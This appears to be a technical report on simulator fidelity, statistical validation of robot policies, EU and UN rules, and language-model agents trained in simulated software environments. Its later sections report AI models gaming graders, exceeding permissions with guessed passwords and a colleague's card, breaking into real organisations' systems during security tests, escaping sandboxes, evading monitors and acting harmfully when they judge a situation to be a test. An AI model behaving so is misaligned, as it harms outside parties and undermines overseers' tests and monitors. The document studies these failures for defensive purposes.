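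The case for tolerance is that the world doesn't hold still. A simulator can be exact for a new robot on a dry floor and wrong a month later, when the gears have worn and someone has spilled oil. Identification can also go badly wrong. Dai and colleagues used recordings from a simulated slippery floor to estimate its friction, and got 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. A policy trained with the wrong value failed every time. The table gives success rates for all their methods in a simulator that none of the policies had trained in:

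| Training method | 15 kg load | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of simulators | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range of simulators | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range, with adaptation to recent motion | 70% | 95% |
| One simulator with fitted load and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Retraining in a network adjusted to the new conditions | 97% | 99% |

Fitting worked extremely well for the load but didn't help with the friction. Adaptation worked for both, though less reliably for the load. Retraining did best, but Dai and colleagues designed that method, and it needed new data for each condition. The results in the table come only from simulation. On the real robot, Dai and colleagues compared only the narrow range with retraining.

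Limited computing time is another reason to combine approaches. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) presents a method for choosing among simulators that differ in accuracy and in the computing time they need. In each round, the method picks the simulator expected to reveal the most, per unit of computing time, about which of several candidate policies is best. On Half-Cheetah, with some simulators made inaccurate by stronger gravity, this earned more reward than always using the fastest simulator, always using the most accurate one, or dividing the computing time equally. The "real" environment was itself simulated, so the study did not test transfer to a real robot.

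The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments. Bjelonic and colleagues measure the robot but vary the ground, and Aljalbout and colleagues generally recommend reducing the gap as far as possible and then training for what remains. A reasonable rule is to measure what stays fixed in service and vary what changes. For the delivery drone, engineers would measure the motor delay and vary the parcel's weight over the range customers may send. Wind changes within a flight, so the policy also needs a way to sense it. Measurements also help set the ranges. If the motor delay is between 18 and 22 milliseconds on every drone in the fleet, training for delays of up to 100 milliseconds only makes the policy more cautious.

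### Revalidation and Reward Reports

Each of these methods depends on facts that can change after release, and different changes call for different checks. For the drone, a plan might look like this:

| Change | What it may invalidate | What the engineers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New propellers, motors or firmware | The fitted parameters and the monitor's threshold | Record test flights, refit the simulator, reset the threshold |
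| New version of the simulator | Fitted parameters that compensated for errors in the old version | Replay the flight logs and refit if necessary |
| Retrained policy | All results for the old policy | Count the conditions in the training logs, then repeat the verification tests |
| Stronger winds or heavier parcels allowed | The ranges used in training and the worst-case set | Widen both, retrain, and fly at a closed site |
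| New alarm threshold or fallback | The speed limit and the handover tests | Introduce faults at the highest permitted speed |

Some changes require others. New propellers may mean that engineers have to refit the simulator, then retrain the policy and also repeat the checks in the third row.

The team also needs a record of what changed and why. In 2022, the Center for Human-Compatible AI proposed one called a Reward Report. It begins with the system's details and the purpose of the optimisation, including why reinforcement learning is suitable. It then describes how the system may affect different groups of people, how it works, how the developers evaluated it and how it will be maintained. The report ends with a change log. Developers start the report before release and keep adding to it afterwards, so the design assumptions and the later evidence about them are in the same document.

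The Center's examples include a film recommender, a game-playing program and a hypothetical system for merging traffic. They show how to fill in the report but not whether doing so prevents accidents. The report also focuses mainly on rewards and social effects, so a drone team would have to add its simulator's version, fitted parameters and known defects to the technical sections.

A useful log entry for the drone would record a measurement and the decision it led to. For example, an entry might record that the simulator's error in hovering flight rose from 0.1 to 0.4 m/s², twice the limit, after the fleet received propellers with 3% more thrust. The engineers refitted the simulator's thrust, which brought the error back to 0.1, and repeated the landing tests with the existing policy. They also reset the monitor's threshold, because the old one would have flagged the new propellers as a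 fault. If a drone later lands too hard, an investigator can see which propellers, simulator and policy were in use that day, and which tests the engineers had run on that combination.

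## Evidence that a training environment is good enough

A simulator can meet its limits on prediction error and timing and still give the wrong success rate for a policy. To check for this, engineers have to run policies in both the simulator and the real environment and compare the results.

### Paired tests and four ways to score them

In a paired test, engineers freeze several trained policies and run each one in the simulator and on the real machine, with the same starting conditions, time limit and definition of success. The test measures the performance gap for each policy and shows whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly.

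In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) tested a learned simulator for a surgical robot. The simulator generates video of what the robot's camera would see after each movement. The researchers ran each policy on the real robot first, then started each simulated run from the first camera frame of the corresponding real run. Matching the starts lets engineers compare individual runs as well as overall success rates. A policy may succeed in half its runs in both settings but from different starts, in which case the simulator gives the right success rate without reproducing the causes of failure.

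Researchers usually summarise the results with one or more of four measures. Let Sᵢ and Rᵢ be the success rates of policy i in simulation and in reality, S̄ and R̄ their averages, and n the number of policies.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of results follow a straight line:

r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² )

Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, however steep or high the line is. *Rank correlation*, also called Spearman correlation, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their success rates.

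*Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good therefore adds little. *Mean bias error* is the average amount by which the simulator overstates success:

MBE = (1/n) Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

The table applies these measures to two invented simulators and the same four policies:

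| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Pearson | Rank | MMRV | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | | | | |
| Simulator A | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | +20 points |
| Simulator B | 50% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 points | 0 |

Correlation helps an engineer choose between policies, but checking a safety requirement takes an accurate absolute success rate. Simulator A has a perfect correlation and no rank violations, yet every score is 20 points too high. It is still the better tool for choosing a policy, because it ranks policy 4 highest, while Simulator B ranks policy 3 highest, and policy 3's real success rate is 10 points lower. But if the requirement is a success rate of at least 80%, two policies meet it in Simulator A and none meets it in reality. Policy 4 fails in 30% of real runs, three times as often as in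 the simulator.

An engineer could correct Simulator A's scores by subtracting 20 points. The correction would be accurate for a fifth policy only if that policy's score is also 20 points too high. This is plausible if the policy resembles the other four, but doubtful if it was trained in Simulator A.

Correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. If they add a fifth policy that fails every time in both settings, Simulator B's Pearson correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.93, although it still ranks the other four incorrectly. A high correlation may therefore show only that the simulator separates good policies from very bad ones.

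### What recent studies found

The surgical simulator had a bias like Simulator A's. Zbinden and colleagues tested three kinds of policy, each after half and full training, on four suturing tasks such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. They did ten real runs of each combination. Simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.72, but simulated success was 14 points too high on average.

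They also built a version of the simulator without recordings of failed attempts, and its success rates were 32.5 points too high. Its average MMRV was 0.146, against 0.129 for the full version, so a team that checked only the ranking would hardly have noticed the difference. In one typical error, it showed a needle snapping into a misaligned gripper. The simulators in Singh's audit, which learned from recordings without any falls, had the same weakness.

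Simulators can also understate success. The tabletop reconstruction by Sato and colleagues did so by up to 14 points, yet it had Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on its two tasks and an MMRV of zero on both. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because each correlation comes from only three policies. If simulated and real results were unrelated, three policies would still give a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time, and the simulator would rank them correctly one time in six. Agreement on both tasks makes luck less likely.

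In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) present software that builds simulated scenes from video. They tested five pretrained policies on four easier tasks, and three policies with extra training on three harder ones. The mean Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018. Here too, each task had only a few policies.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a broader comparison of three existing simulators. It used five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers ran them on nine tabletop tasks, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. In separate tests, they changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects. The table gives the rank correlation with reality for each change:

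| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instruction changed, but its ranking was useless under changes in lighting or contrast. A simulator's overall correlation can hide such differences, so engineers should calculate it separately for each condition in their operational design domain. Unfamiliar objects reduced performance most on the real robot and in REALM, but layout changes reduced it most in VLA-Arena, so an engineer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness.

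The real results are uncertain. For each type of change, each policy had five real runs per task, or about 45 across the nine tasks. At a success rate of 50%, 45 runs leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so policies of similar quality can easily swap ranks by chance. With five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9. The study is better evidence that simulators differ from one condition to another than that REALM is the best of the three.

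A high correlation between simulated and real results may not be based on failure rates. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared eight policies' scores in a video-generating simulator with their positions on a public leaderboard of real-robot tests. Using 4,186 simulated runs, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970. A language model that can interpret video scored each run from 0 to 5, giving partial credit if the policy was making progress before the simulation went wrong. This is a sensible way to rank policies with an imperfect simulator, but a score out of five can't show whether a policy fails in 1% of runs or 10%.

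Some studies that are described as comparing simulation with reality test different policies in each. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of teaching robots from videos of people. For each method and task, it trained one policy for the simulator and another for the real robot. The Pearson correlation of 0.89 between the simulated and real results therefore shows that the methods perform similarly in the two settings, but not how well a policy trained for the simulator would work on the robot. The correlation also pools four tasks of very different difficulty. In simulation, the methods succeeded in 57% to 82% of runs at putting a mug on a plate, but only 2% to 35% at fitting a ring over a peg. If the second task is also harder in reality, that alone raises the correlation.

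### Policies that trained in the simulator

Nearly all the policies in these studies learned by imitation, from recorded demonstrations. The same is true of the policies in *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, and in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026). Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning gives a policy an incentive to exploit flaws in the simulator, so a correlation measured on imitation-trained policies may not hold for policies trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator.

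Ranawaka and colleagues provide a hint of what can happen. They took a pretrained policy and gave it further training on demonstrations from their simulator. The table shows success rates on 13 tasks that the demonstrations covered and seven that they did not:

| | Simulation | Reality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered tasks, before training | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Covered tasks, after training | 61% | 46% | 15 points |
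| Other tasks, before training | 37% | 26% | 11 points |
| Other tasks, after training | 33% | 26% | 7 points |

The training improved the policy by 18 points on the real robot, but the simulator overstated the gain at 31 points. A second policy, trained from a different starting point, reached 51% on the covered tasks in simulation and 45% in reality. The first policy therefore led by 10 points in simulation but by only one on the robot. The training was imitation learning, which exploits a simulator's errors much less than reinforcement learning does.

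Correlation can fall even if the policies exploit nothing. Suppose each simulated score equals the real success rate plus an independent error. If the real rates have a standard deviation of σ_R and the errors have one of σ_E, the Pearson correlation is

r = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_E²)

The correlation is 0.95 for a mixed group of policies with σ_R = 15 points and σ_E = 5. After training, the remaining candidates may all be fairly good, with σ_R = 3. The correlation among them then falls to 0.51, even though the simulator is just as accurate. Exploitation would lower it further, because the errors would no longer be independent of what training selects.

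Engineers should therefore repeat the paired test with policies trained in the simulator, including several versions saved during the same training run. If the success rate in simulation keeps rising after the real success rate has levelled off, the later versions are probably learning the simulator's errors.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

A requirement on rare failures needs far more trials than a ranking. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most p with 95% confidence, engineers need enough failure-free trials to make this probability 5% or less:

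n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, the answer is 299. A policy that failed more often than that would get through 299 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. For small p, the formula is close to 3/p. The table adds the flight time for the delivery drone from earlier sections, whose trips last about 13 minutes:

| Highest failure rate | Failure-free trials | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
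| 1% | 299 | 65 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 27 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 270 days |

If one trial fails, the engineers can still support the 1% claim, but they need 473 trials in total. They have to choose the number in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if they test until the results look good enough.

A policy that only just meets the requirement will probably not pass. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Testing more policies makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If engineers test 14 different policies that all fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. They should count every policy they tested, including those they discarded.

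The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions occur in the same proportions as in service. Suppose the 299 flights consist of 23 a day for 13 days. Flights on the same day share the weather, the batteries and perhaps a fault in the drone, so they provide less information than flights on separate days. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)c

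where m is the number of flights per day and c the correlation between the outcomes of two flights on the same day. With m = 23 and c = 0.1, the 299 flights are worth about 93 independent ones, which supports a failure rate of at most 3.2%. Engineers can't estimate c from flights that all succeeded, so they have to assume a value or spread the flights over more days.

A team could complete 29,956 simulated runs overnight, but those runs would measure the drone's failure rate only in the simulator. To make a claim about the real drone, the team also needs a way to use data from real flights.

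### Combining simulated and real trials

Pooling the simulated and real trials is a mistake. Suppose a delivery robot collides in 240 of 10,000 simulated runs (2.4%) and 20 of 500 real runs (4%). The pooled rate is 2.5%, with a margin of only about 0.3 points either way. The simulated runs so outnumber the real ones that their bias determines the result.

A sounder method uses the real runs to correct the simulator. The engineers also simulate the 500 real runs, each from the same starting conditions, and estimate the real collision rate as

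p = (simulated rate in the large set) + (real rate − simulated rate in the paired set)

Suppose that in the paired set of 500 starts, the robot collides in both settings from 8 starts, only in reality from 12, and only in simulation from 2. The paired collision rates are 4% in reality and 2% in simulation, so the estimate is 2.4% + (4% − 2%) = 4.4%. It is higher than 4% because the 500 starts were slightly easier than average in simulation.

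The margin is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the real runs alone, so with the simulator the team needs about a quarter fewer real runs for the same precision. This reduction depends on the simulated collisions happening from the same starts as the real ones. If the 20 real and 10 simulated collisions all came from different starts, the margin would grow to 2.2 points, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator or give it less weight. Statisticians call this way of combining real and simulated runs prediction-powered inference, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) applies it to robots.

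The correction does not require an accurate simulator, but it relies on other assumptions. The real runs must start from a random sample of the conditions in service, and the large simulated set must follow the same distribution. The policy and the definition of a collision must be the same in all runs, real and simulated. The engineers must not have used the 500 real runs to tune the simulator, since it would then match those runs better than new ones.

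The method helps little with very rare failures. If the robot never collides in the paired real runs, they contain no examples of the failures that the simulator might be missing. Some teams instead count each simulated run as a fraction of a real one. For example, 10,000 failure-free simulated runs at a weight of 1% would count as 100 real runs and reduce the number of real trials needed from 299 to 199. This reduction is justified only if the weight is accurate, which failure-free tests cannot show.

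Engineers can also use the simulator to decide which conditions to test in real flights. Suppose nearly all the drone's simulated failures occur in strong wind, which it meets on 5% of flights. If it completes 299 real flights in strong wind without a failure, its failure rate there is at most 1%, with 95% confidence, and strong wind adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This takes far fewer flights than random sampling would. But any claim about the overall rate assumes that the simulator is right about the other 95% of flights, so the team still needs some real flights in weaker wind to look for failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

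### Credibility rules for automated vehicles

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation as part of the evidence, alongside physical tests, if they show that the simulation is credible. The regulation divides credibility into five properties:

| Property | What the manufacturer has to show |
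|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound |
| Usability | That its users have suitable training and a managed process |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the vehicle's operational design domain and the assessment in question |

To show accuracy, the manufacturer selects measures of performance, compares simulated and physical results in scenarios that cover as much of the domain as possible, and describes the remaining uncertainty. It also analyses which inputs affect the results most. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement, so the manufacturer proposes one and the approval authority reviews the evidence. A manufacturer could in principle propose a threshold based only on correlation, which Simulator A would meet.

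The regulation does give an indicative safety limit for the vehicle itself, one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the formula above, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence, which would take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night more than three years. No manufacturer can do this before approval, so the safety case has to combine simulation, track and road tests, an audit of the company's safety management, and reports from vehicles in service.

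United Nations rules are similar. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, allows simulation particularly for scenarios that are hard to create on a track or public road. The manufacturer must show that the simulation tool is valid for the scenario in question, including that its results correlate with physical tests. Engineers often use "correlation" loosely to mean agreement, and a safety argument needs agreement, which is the stronger requirement. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving use the same five properties as the EU regulation.

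These rules apply to simulation used as evidence for approval. They do not directly regulate a simulator used only to train a policy, although the policy still has to pass the tests. If a manufacturer trains and tests in the same simulator, the credibility assessment should include policies trained there, for the reasons given above, but the rules do not explicitly require this.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

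The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, sets requirements for data (Article 10) and for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) in systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and systems that serve as safety components of some regulated products, which originally included lifts and medical devices.

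Neither article applies directly to cars or drones, which have their own safety laws. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the articles into account when it writes new rules under those laws, so they could influence later versions of Regulation 2022/1426.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for products, instead of August 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

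Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These criteria resemble the four data properties that AMLAS-RL applies to simulators. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will work, which is close to a requirement for environment alignment. Developers must record what they assume the data represent and identify any gaps. A list of a simulator's known defects would meet part of that duty.

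It is less clear whether a simulator counts as a data set. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which covers the transitions that a simulator generates. But Article 10 applies "whenever such data sets are used", and a developer could argue that a simulator is a program that produces data on demand rather than a data set. If the article does apply, a reviewer would need to examine both the training logs and the simulator, with real measurements for comparison. The logged transitions depend on the policies that generated them, and may contain few examples of a condition that the simulator can model well. They also can't show that the simulator omits a mechanism, such as battery ageing.

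Article 15 avoids this problem because it applies to the finished system, regardless of how developers trained it. The system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in its environment, including those from its interaction with people. A policy that works only in its simulator would fail these requirements.

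The article requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the measures used to assess it, but sets no failure rate, number of trials or method of comparing simulation with reality. If a developer took the accuracy figure from Simulator A, the instructions for policy 4 would list a 90% success rate for a machine that succeeds 70% of the time. For the figure to be useful to a buyer, the developer would have to state whether it came from simulated or real trials, how many trials were run, and under what conditions.

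## Language-model agents trained in software environments

A language-model agent acts on a computer instead of through motors. A language model is a neural network that generates text. In an agent, some of that text is commands. A program runs these and returns the results to the model. A shop might train such an agent on a software copy of its systems, then use it to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. The copy does not have to simulate friction or wind, but its errors can still teach the agent habits that fail with real customers.

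### How the training works

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of these environments, describe them as POMDPs, like a robot's. The state includes files, databases and web pages. The agent's actions are mostly text, and its observations are whatever comes back, such as a program's output. (The survey also uses the term "environment-agent alignment", but means training the agent to earn the highest return.)

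In one common training method, group relative policy optimisation, the agent attempts the same task several times. A grader, usually a program, gives each attempt a reward rᵢ, from which the method calculates an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If four of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, every success has an advantage of +1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6.

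The calculation doesn't depend on how an attempt got its reward. Suppose a task is impossible because a file is missing, and one attempt in eight passes by exploiting a flaw in the grader. That attempt also gets +2.6, so training reinforces the cheating more strongly than it reinforces an honest success on a task the agent solves half the time.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that this happens in 66% of groups of eight when the agent has a 5% chance of success per attempt. Their environments therefore give partial credit:

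R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ

Φ measures how much of the required work the agent's final files contain, on a scale from 0 to 1. Partial credit helps the agent learn, but it also gives the agent another score to exploit. Hu and colleagues accept an environment only if 14 deliberate attempts to game Φ all score zero, though this check covers only tricks that somebody thought of. They also require that the program that calculates Φ share no code with the one that decides whether the agent passes, so that a bug in one does not carry over to the other.

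### The parts of a software environment

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, extend the idea of an environment's physics to software, where it consists of how a text parser, a screen or an outside tool responds. The table gives an invented mismatch for each part of the shop's training environment:

| Part | Difference from production | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|---|
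| Tools and interfaces | In training, an error always means that no payment went out; the real service sometimes pays and then reports an error | To retry after every error, which pays some customers twice |
| Stored data | Each training customer has one record; real customers may have several | To use the first record it finds |
| Simulated users | They always give the right order number | To issue refunds without checking the order |
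| Permissions | The training account can change any record | To use whatever access it has |
| Grader | It checks that the refund arrived, but not that the agent checked for fraud | To skip the fraud check |
| Boundary to outside systems | Every system within reach is simulated | To treat every system within reach as part of the task |

Defects like these occur in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026 so that it could overhaul them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable graders and broken tasks. A few months earlier, a model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to game a reward for honesty.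 Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes training tasks on mock websites where a defect blocked the intended solution. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes exceeded its permissions in these tasks by guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one task it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox, an isolated system for running programs safely. The website was fake, so nobody lost money, but the same habit would be harmful with a real card. Anthropic found that the model used the sandbox to justify reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of its training episodes.

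To see what defective environments can do, Anthropic trained a version of another model, Opus 4.8, on environments that encourage cheating. In a simplified simulation of an attack on an outside company, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. The training used a high concentration of bad environments, so the experiment shows that they can cause such behaviour, but not how much a few of them contribute in ordinary training.

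### Fidelity and simulated users

Li and colleagues judge environments by four qualities: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. They find that methods for checking correctness are well established, but the other three qualities are under-researched. An environment can therefore pass the usual checks, which confirm that its tasks are solvable and its grader works, and still respond differently from the real system.

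A simulated user is typically a second language model that plays the customer by following written instructions. Suppose these simulated customers give the right order number 99% of the time, but real customers give it only 90% of the time. An agent that never checks the number will refund the wrong order in 1% of simulated conversations and 10% of real ones, while an agent that always checks will do equally well in both.

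The shop could measure the difference with a paired test, in which real and simulated customers bring the same problems to the agent. To find out what to correct in the simulation, it should also count how often customers in each group give a wrong detail, change their minds or give up.

A simulated person can also affect an agent's behaviour by seeming fake. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 through simulated security exercises in which another language model wrote the human messages. In 24% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it described the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Anthropic acknowledges that messages written by a language model can reveal that an exercise is simulated. A shop's agent that recognised the simulated customers in its training as fake might learn to treat them less carefully than it should treat real ones.

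### A coverage rule that a program can check

Coverage is easier to measure than fidelity because engineers can count the conditions in the training tasks without examining the real system. TEV-Gym, a dataset built by Hu and colleagues, has 1,170 environments in seven fields, including data engineering and computer security. In each environment, the agent has to complete a task using files that were deliberately damaged by software, for instance by duplicating records.

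Hu and colleagues label every environment on 19 axes, such as the scale of the task, the tools it needs and the type of damage. They require every valid pair of values from any two axes to appear in at least one environment. When pairs are missing, a program picks the new environment that adds the most of them. This prevents a dataset from containing, for example, large tasks and duplicate records but no large task with duplicate records.

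The shop could apply the rule to five axes with four values each: the type of request, the customer's behaviour, the state of the records, tool faults and the agent's permissions. These make 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs of values. Each environment covers ten pairs, so the shop needs at least 16 environments, and 16 are enough if they are chosen well. A reviewer could check the result from the labels in seconds.

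The rule does not guarantee that every combination of three conditions appears. The same 16 environments contain at most 160 of the 640 possible triples, so the agent might never see an impatient customer, a duplicate record and a payment fault together. One occurrence of a pair may also be too little to learn from, just as the CoinRun agent could ignore a rare misplaced coin. The shop should require dangerous pairs to appear in a minimum share of training episodes.

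The choice of axes matters as much as the pairing. Some of the 19 axes, such as licence type, are for record-keeping, and none specifically covers users, permissions or outside systems. Hu and colleagues also exclude tasks that depend on live services. Their dataset could therefore satisfy the rule completely without preparing an agent for users, permissions or outside systems.

### The boundary as a domain assumption

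An agent that can run commands may affect systems outside its training or test environment. OpenAI counts training runs for its most advanced models among its highest-risk workloads because they can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. However, its monitoring did not cover every training run.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second major AI company to disclose this kind of incident that month. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

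Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests whose instructions told each model that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open, and neither company knew.

The requirement R was that the test should not harm anyone outside it. The policy π attacked systems that it treated as part of the exercise, which could satisfy R only if every system within reach belonged to the exercise. That condition is the domain assumption D in the relation D, π ⊨ R, and it was false.

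Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems. Before this, it had generally reviewed only a sample of such records. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

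The models responded differently when they reached real systems. One eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Another recognised a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but assumed it was part of the exercise and continued. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated while it published harmful software, which ran on 15 outside systems. The model in the January incident tried to end the task when it could no longer reach its target, but the command for doing so did not work. It later broke into another organisation's systems. The environment must therefore also give the model a reliable way to stop.

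In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and to the models' false beliefs about it. In September, it said its claims about those beliefs had been too strong. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

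Training may have encouraged this bias. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models have learned to assume a simulation when unsure. Such a rule would be correct throughout training but wrong on the real internet, like the CoinRun agent's rule of running to the right. However, Anthropic found no definitive cause, and milder forms of the biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

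### Requirements for isolation

In August, Anthropic asked its testing partners to run security tests without internet access by default and to have the isolation verified before every test. It also asked them to confirm that each task is solvable, state what the model may and may not do, and monitor the run so that they can end it if the model exceeds those limits. The isolation check has to cover indirect routes, because Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it had found inside the exercise.

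The wording of the instructions matters too. "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the environment, and a model may reason from it even when it is false. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead, which applies even if somebody has left a connection open.

Network controls also have to block the connection, because the model may not follow an instruction. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

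Isolation also differs from an ordinary domain assumption, such as Jackson's that a lift coasts 8 inches, because a capable agent can make it false by breaking out of its sandbox. OpenAI's models did so in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Engineers should therefore treat isolation as a requirement on the sandbox and test it against the agent. Anthropic asks partners to have the model look for a way out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one.

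Some tests need a real internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in July, and the model targeted a real software project after its first attempts at the exercise failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In such tests, a live monitor has to enforce the limits that a sealed network would otherwise impose.

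The monitor must not depend on the agent's account of the situation. Anthropic checked how well one of its monitors, which reviews records after a run, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the internet as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The delivery vehicle's braking filter had a similar weakness because it used the same wrong friction value as the simulator.

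### When an agent can tell a test from real use

If an agent behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested, tests are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. A robot's policy can also respond differently to simulated and real images, but a language model can reason explicitly about signs of a test, such as invented company names or messages that sound machine-written.

Let q be the share of runs in which the agent takes its situation to be a test. If h_T is its rate of harmful actions in those runs and h_R its rate in the others, the overall rate is

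h = q · h_T + (1 − q) · h_R

Suppose q is 90% in testing and 2% in real use. The table shows two invented agents:

| | Harm when it assumes a test | Harm when it assumes real use | Rate in testing | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.1% | 5% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Agent B | 40% | 0.1% | 36% | 0.9% |

Agent A behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, while Agent B is careless when it thinks nothing is real. Agent A seems far safer in testing but does more than five times as much harm as Agent B in real use. Running the same test more times would give more precise estimates of both agents' rates of harm in testing, but it would not reveal that Agent A does more harm in real use.

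Anthropic's September results look more like Agent B. In a simulated security exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model stated a belief that the situation was fake in some way, and the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation. The percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use because the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour.

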